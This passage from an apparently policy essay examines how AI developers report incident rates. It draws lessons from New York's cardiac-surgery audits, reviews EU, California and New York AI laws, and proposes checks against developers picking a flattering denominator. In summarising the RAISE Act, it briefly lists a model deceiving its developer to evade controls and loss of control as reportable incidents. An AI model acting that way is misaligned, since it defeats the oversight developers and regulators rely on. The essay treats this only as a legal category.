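Hospitals once had the same advantage over the public. New York reduced it by collecting detailed clinical data on every bypass patient in the state, so a hospital could not choose which operations to report (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*). An expert committee of independent practising heart surgeons, cardiologists and other professionals has guided the programme since 1989 (University at Albany, *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*).

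Ritley and Romano (2011), in *The State of Cardiac Revascularization Outcomes Reporting*, interviewed the officials who ran such programmes in four states. New York had developed its own definitions of risk factors with hospitals and the committee, basing each one on something an auditor could find in a medical record. Hospitals disliked these definitions because they differed from those of the national surgeons' registry, and pressed the state to adopt the registry's instead.

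In 2008 the state audited six of about 30 heart surgery programmes on site. It also reviewed records from every hospital for all patients reported as unstable, in shock or with liver failure. If it suspected that hospitals were over-reporting a risk factor, it checked every patient recorded with that factor. It also compared the hospitals' data with death records and with the discharge records that hospitals submit separately, so leaving out an operation or a death could create a mismatch.

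It makes sense for auditors to concentrate on the suspicious labels, because high overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter. *Transatlantic analysis of patient profiles and mid-term survival* reports that outside auditors visit a random 10% of the national registry's sites each year and consistently find more than 95% agreement with medical records. In the earlier upcoding example, an auditor who checked a random sample of all Developer B's labels would have found 99% of them correct.

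Other states added safeguards. Massachusetts reviews by hand every case with an adverse outcome and a sample of the rest, according to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*. The state also had a committee of doctors, an ethicist and religious leaders, rather than the hospitals, decide which exceptional cases to exclude from its results. A New Jersey rule, published on the legal website Justia, bars anyone with a financial or family interest in a hospital from auditing it.

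These audits could show whether hospitals had described their surgical patients correctly, but they could not identify patients whom surgeons had turned away. In 2003 New York began a separate study of people having diagnostic catheterisation, a test that doctors often use to decide whether someone needs surgery. One aim was to track where patients went afterwards. Eighteen hospitals take part, according to the University at Albany. Such a study comes much closer to measuring selection than an audit of surgical records does, though it misses anyone who never gets the test.

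The process was also slow, and New York did not publish its 1999 results until September 2002. An AI developer might replace its model several times in three years, so an AI auditor would have to publish provisional figures quickly and correct them later.

### What AI laws require

No AI law in force in the EU, California or New York sets a method for calculating incident rates or requires developers to publish their case mix.

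| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the company must report or collect | Rules on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main obligations start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents, and monitoring data after release | No method for analysing the data |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Serious incidents, and monitoring data after release | No method for analysing the data |
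| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | None |

The EU classes many AI systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services as "high-risk". Amendments published in July 2026 postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

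The Act and its code of practice also require companies to collect and analyse relevant data after release, which could include usage data. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse it. A developer could therefore comply with a rate per user, a rate per message or no rate at all. Mengesha and colleagues add that incident reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

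The AI Office could still obtain usage data in an investigation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the amendments let the Office request information, inspect a company's premises and make a company's commitments binding. These powers apply to most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would normally include a developer's own chatbot. In principle, the Office could accept a commitment to publish rates by stratum and then enforce it. But if the Office investigates after a suspicious fall in a rate, it may find that the company kept no record of the queries its system refused.

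The two state laws cover far fewer incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the RAISE Act:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
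- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would probably meet none of these definitions. The Act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would not cover reporting a misleadingly low rate of bad replies about self-harm.

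A RAISE incident report needs only four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. From 2028, the state's Department of Financial Services will publish an annual summary for state leaders that will cover incidents but need not include the amount of use. Developers must also publish transparency reports that state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says California requires the same reports. These describe how a developer expects people to use a model, which may differ greatly from how they actually use it.

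New York's regulator might be able to go further, because the RAISE Act gives it broad rulemaking power that California's law does not grant. But the Act defines an incident so narrowly that it is doubtful this power would cover usage data on everyday harms. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that the federal government may challenge both laws.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also lists China and South Korea among the jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates by November 2025. China's rules require companies to report illegal content.

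### Matching a rate to a claim

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a measurement must establish before anyone uses it to compare deployed systems. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of looking for a claim the available data might support.

OpenAI's self-harm figures from its replay tests show why this is useful. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 5.1 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 in 3.7. OpenAI published these rates to check its forecasts, but suppose someone cited the 27% fall as evidence that GPT-5.4 is safer for people who talk about self-harm.

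| The contract asks about | What the published rates use | What the claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: does the outcome represent what is claimed? | Replies that a grading model judged unsafe | Evidence that these judgments track harm to users |
| Exposure: how many opportunities were there? | All replies in the sample, on any subject | Replies in conversations about self-harm |
| Domain: which uses does the claim cover? | ChatGPT's "Thinking" models, for users who share their data, with several kinds of chat left out | A claim limited to that traffic, or data on the rest |
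| Capture: how did the events enter the data? | OpenAI's automatic grading | The grader's error rate on each model's replies |
| Governance: who controls the evidence? | OpenAI holds the logs and defines the categories | Someone independent who can repeat the count |

The exposure row weakens the claim most. OpenAI forecast a rate of 5.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, so the new model looked no better than the old one on the same queries. The later fall to 3.7 could mean that users raised self-harm less often. It could also mean that the replay was inaccurate, since the gap is about the size of a typical forecast error. A rate per conversation about self-harm would help show which explanation is right.

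Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their contract is conceptual and that someone still has to turn it into working procedures. The contract alone also can't prevent selection, because a developer could choose the exposure that suited it and then fill in every row honestly.

### Giving outsiders access

The people who know most about a system's exposure usually work for the company that wants a good result. Lin and colleagues call this the access–independence tension. They recommend outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to company records. They would still let companies take part in evaluation, because nobody else has the data.

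An assessor with access to a developer's internal systems could be a good solution if that access covers usage data. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Those assessments mainly cover what a model could do and how well its safeguards hold up. To detect exposure selection, an assessor would also need the filter logs and refusal counts discussed earlier. The assessor would have to choose which conversations to sample, because a developer that made that choice could select its exposure again.

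If access is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can refuse it. Wei and Heim note that the prospect of fines deters people from reporting voluntarily, and that aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. That arrangement suits near misses, which a regulator might never hear about otherwise. For usage data, a legal duty to report seems better, because voluntary reporting would limit any comparison to a self-selected group of companies.

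Insurers have a financial reason to want the same information. Trout and colleagues advise them to work with model providers to track how much their policyholders use AI, and to build a shared database of incidents. Insurers would also need to know what share of that use is high-risk. If an insurer priced a policy for Developer A when 1% of the developer's queries were high-risk, it would expect about 20 incidents in 10 million queries. If that share then rose to 10%, it should expect 109 in the same number of queries.

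Insurance could also provide a cross-check. A developer that pays premiums by the query has a reason to underreport queries to its insurer, but if it also publishes a per-query incident rate, it has a reason to overreport them to the public. Anyone who could see both figures could check whether they match.

### Checks for exposure selection

The most basic protection is to fix the denominator before the measurement period begins. The developer would give an outside body the unit of use, the list of included products, the dates of the period, the definition of each stratum and the version of the classifier that assigns queries to strata. If it later changed any of these, it would publish the result calculated both ways. OpenAI showed that a developer can commit to figures before it inspects the outcomes when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

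An auditor could then look at the case mix before, during and after the period. Suppose 10% of A's queries are high-risk in every month except June, when 4% are. If A publishes its rate for June, the figure would be 4.96 instead of 10.9. Chance could not explain the drop in the high-risk share in a sample of 10 million queries, but school holidays might, so the auditor should compare it with the previous June and check A's log of filter changes.

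With rates and shares for each stratum, anyone can work out how much of a change in the overall rate came from the case mix. Demographers do this by splitting the change into two parts:

part due to case mix = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (r₁ + r₂) / 2

part due to stratum rates = Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (w₁ + w₂) / 2

Here w₁ and w₂ are a stratum's share of use in the two periods, r₁ and r₂ are its incident rates, and the sums run over all strata. Suppose A's high-risk share falls from 10% to 6% and its rate on those queries falls from 100 to 80 per million, while its rate on ordinary queries stays at 1. The overall rate falls by 5.16, from 10.9 to 5.74. The change in case mix accounts for 3.56 of that, or 69%, and the safer model accounts for the other 1.60. A could truthfully announce that its incident rate had almost halved, but readers could see that most of the fall came from answering a smaller share of high-risk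 queries.

The developer should also account for the queries it did not answer. In each stratum,

queries received = answered + refused + redirected

and the three figures should add up in the same way as a company's accounts. Redirected queries should reappear in the records of the model that received them. This equation leaves out people whom the developer barred before they could type anything, so it also needs to report how many accounts it rejected or moved to another product.

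Independent relabelling tests whether the conversations in each stratum fit the developer's description of it. Massachusetts' approach would work well, with reviewers relabelling every recorded incident and a random sample of the other conversations in each stratum. Checking only the incidents would miss upcoding, because most of the ordinary queries that Developer B relabelled as high-risk led to no incident. With a sample of 400 conversations from a stratum, reviewers could estimate the share with wrong labels to within about 5 percentage points. They should not know the developer's label or whether an incident followed, since either could influence their judgment.

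### Privacy, trade secrets and small strata

Relabelling means strangers read conversations about suicide, illness and relationships. Reviewers could read them on the developer's premises with names removed, although people often identify themselves in what they write. Reviewers could also run their own classifier there and take away only the totals. The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act extend companies' legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as health information, to detect and correct bias. This doesn't cover a general audit of incident rates, so an auditor would need another legal basis. The amendments' safeguards, including limits on access and prompt deletion, would still be a sensible model.

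Usage figures are commercially valuable because they show rivals which products are growing and what customers do with them. The RAISE Act lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain the removal where possible and keep the full version for five years. Under a similar rule for exposure, a developer could publish each stratum's share of use and incident rate, and give the total volume only to a regulator. The shares and rates are enough to tell whether the overall rate changed because the mix of uses changed or because safety did. The public could not then calculate total harm, so the regulator should publish at least an approximate figure.

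Small strata cause problems for both privacy and statistics. A table that showed three conversations about self-harm in a rarely used language could expose the people who had them. Rates based on so few conversations would also be unreliable, like the death rates of small hospitals. An auditor can combine several months or merge similar strata, but this hides differences between them. Leaving out every stratum below a minimum size would be simpler, but a developer could then hide its worst results by dividing high-risk queries into categories too small to publish. The auditor should therefore set the categories and publish one combined rate for everything left out.
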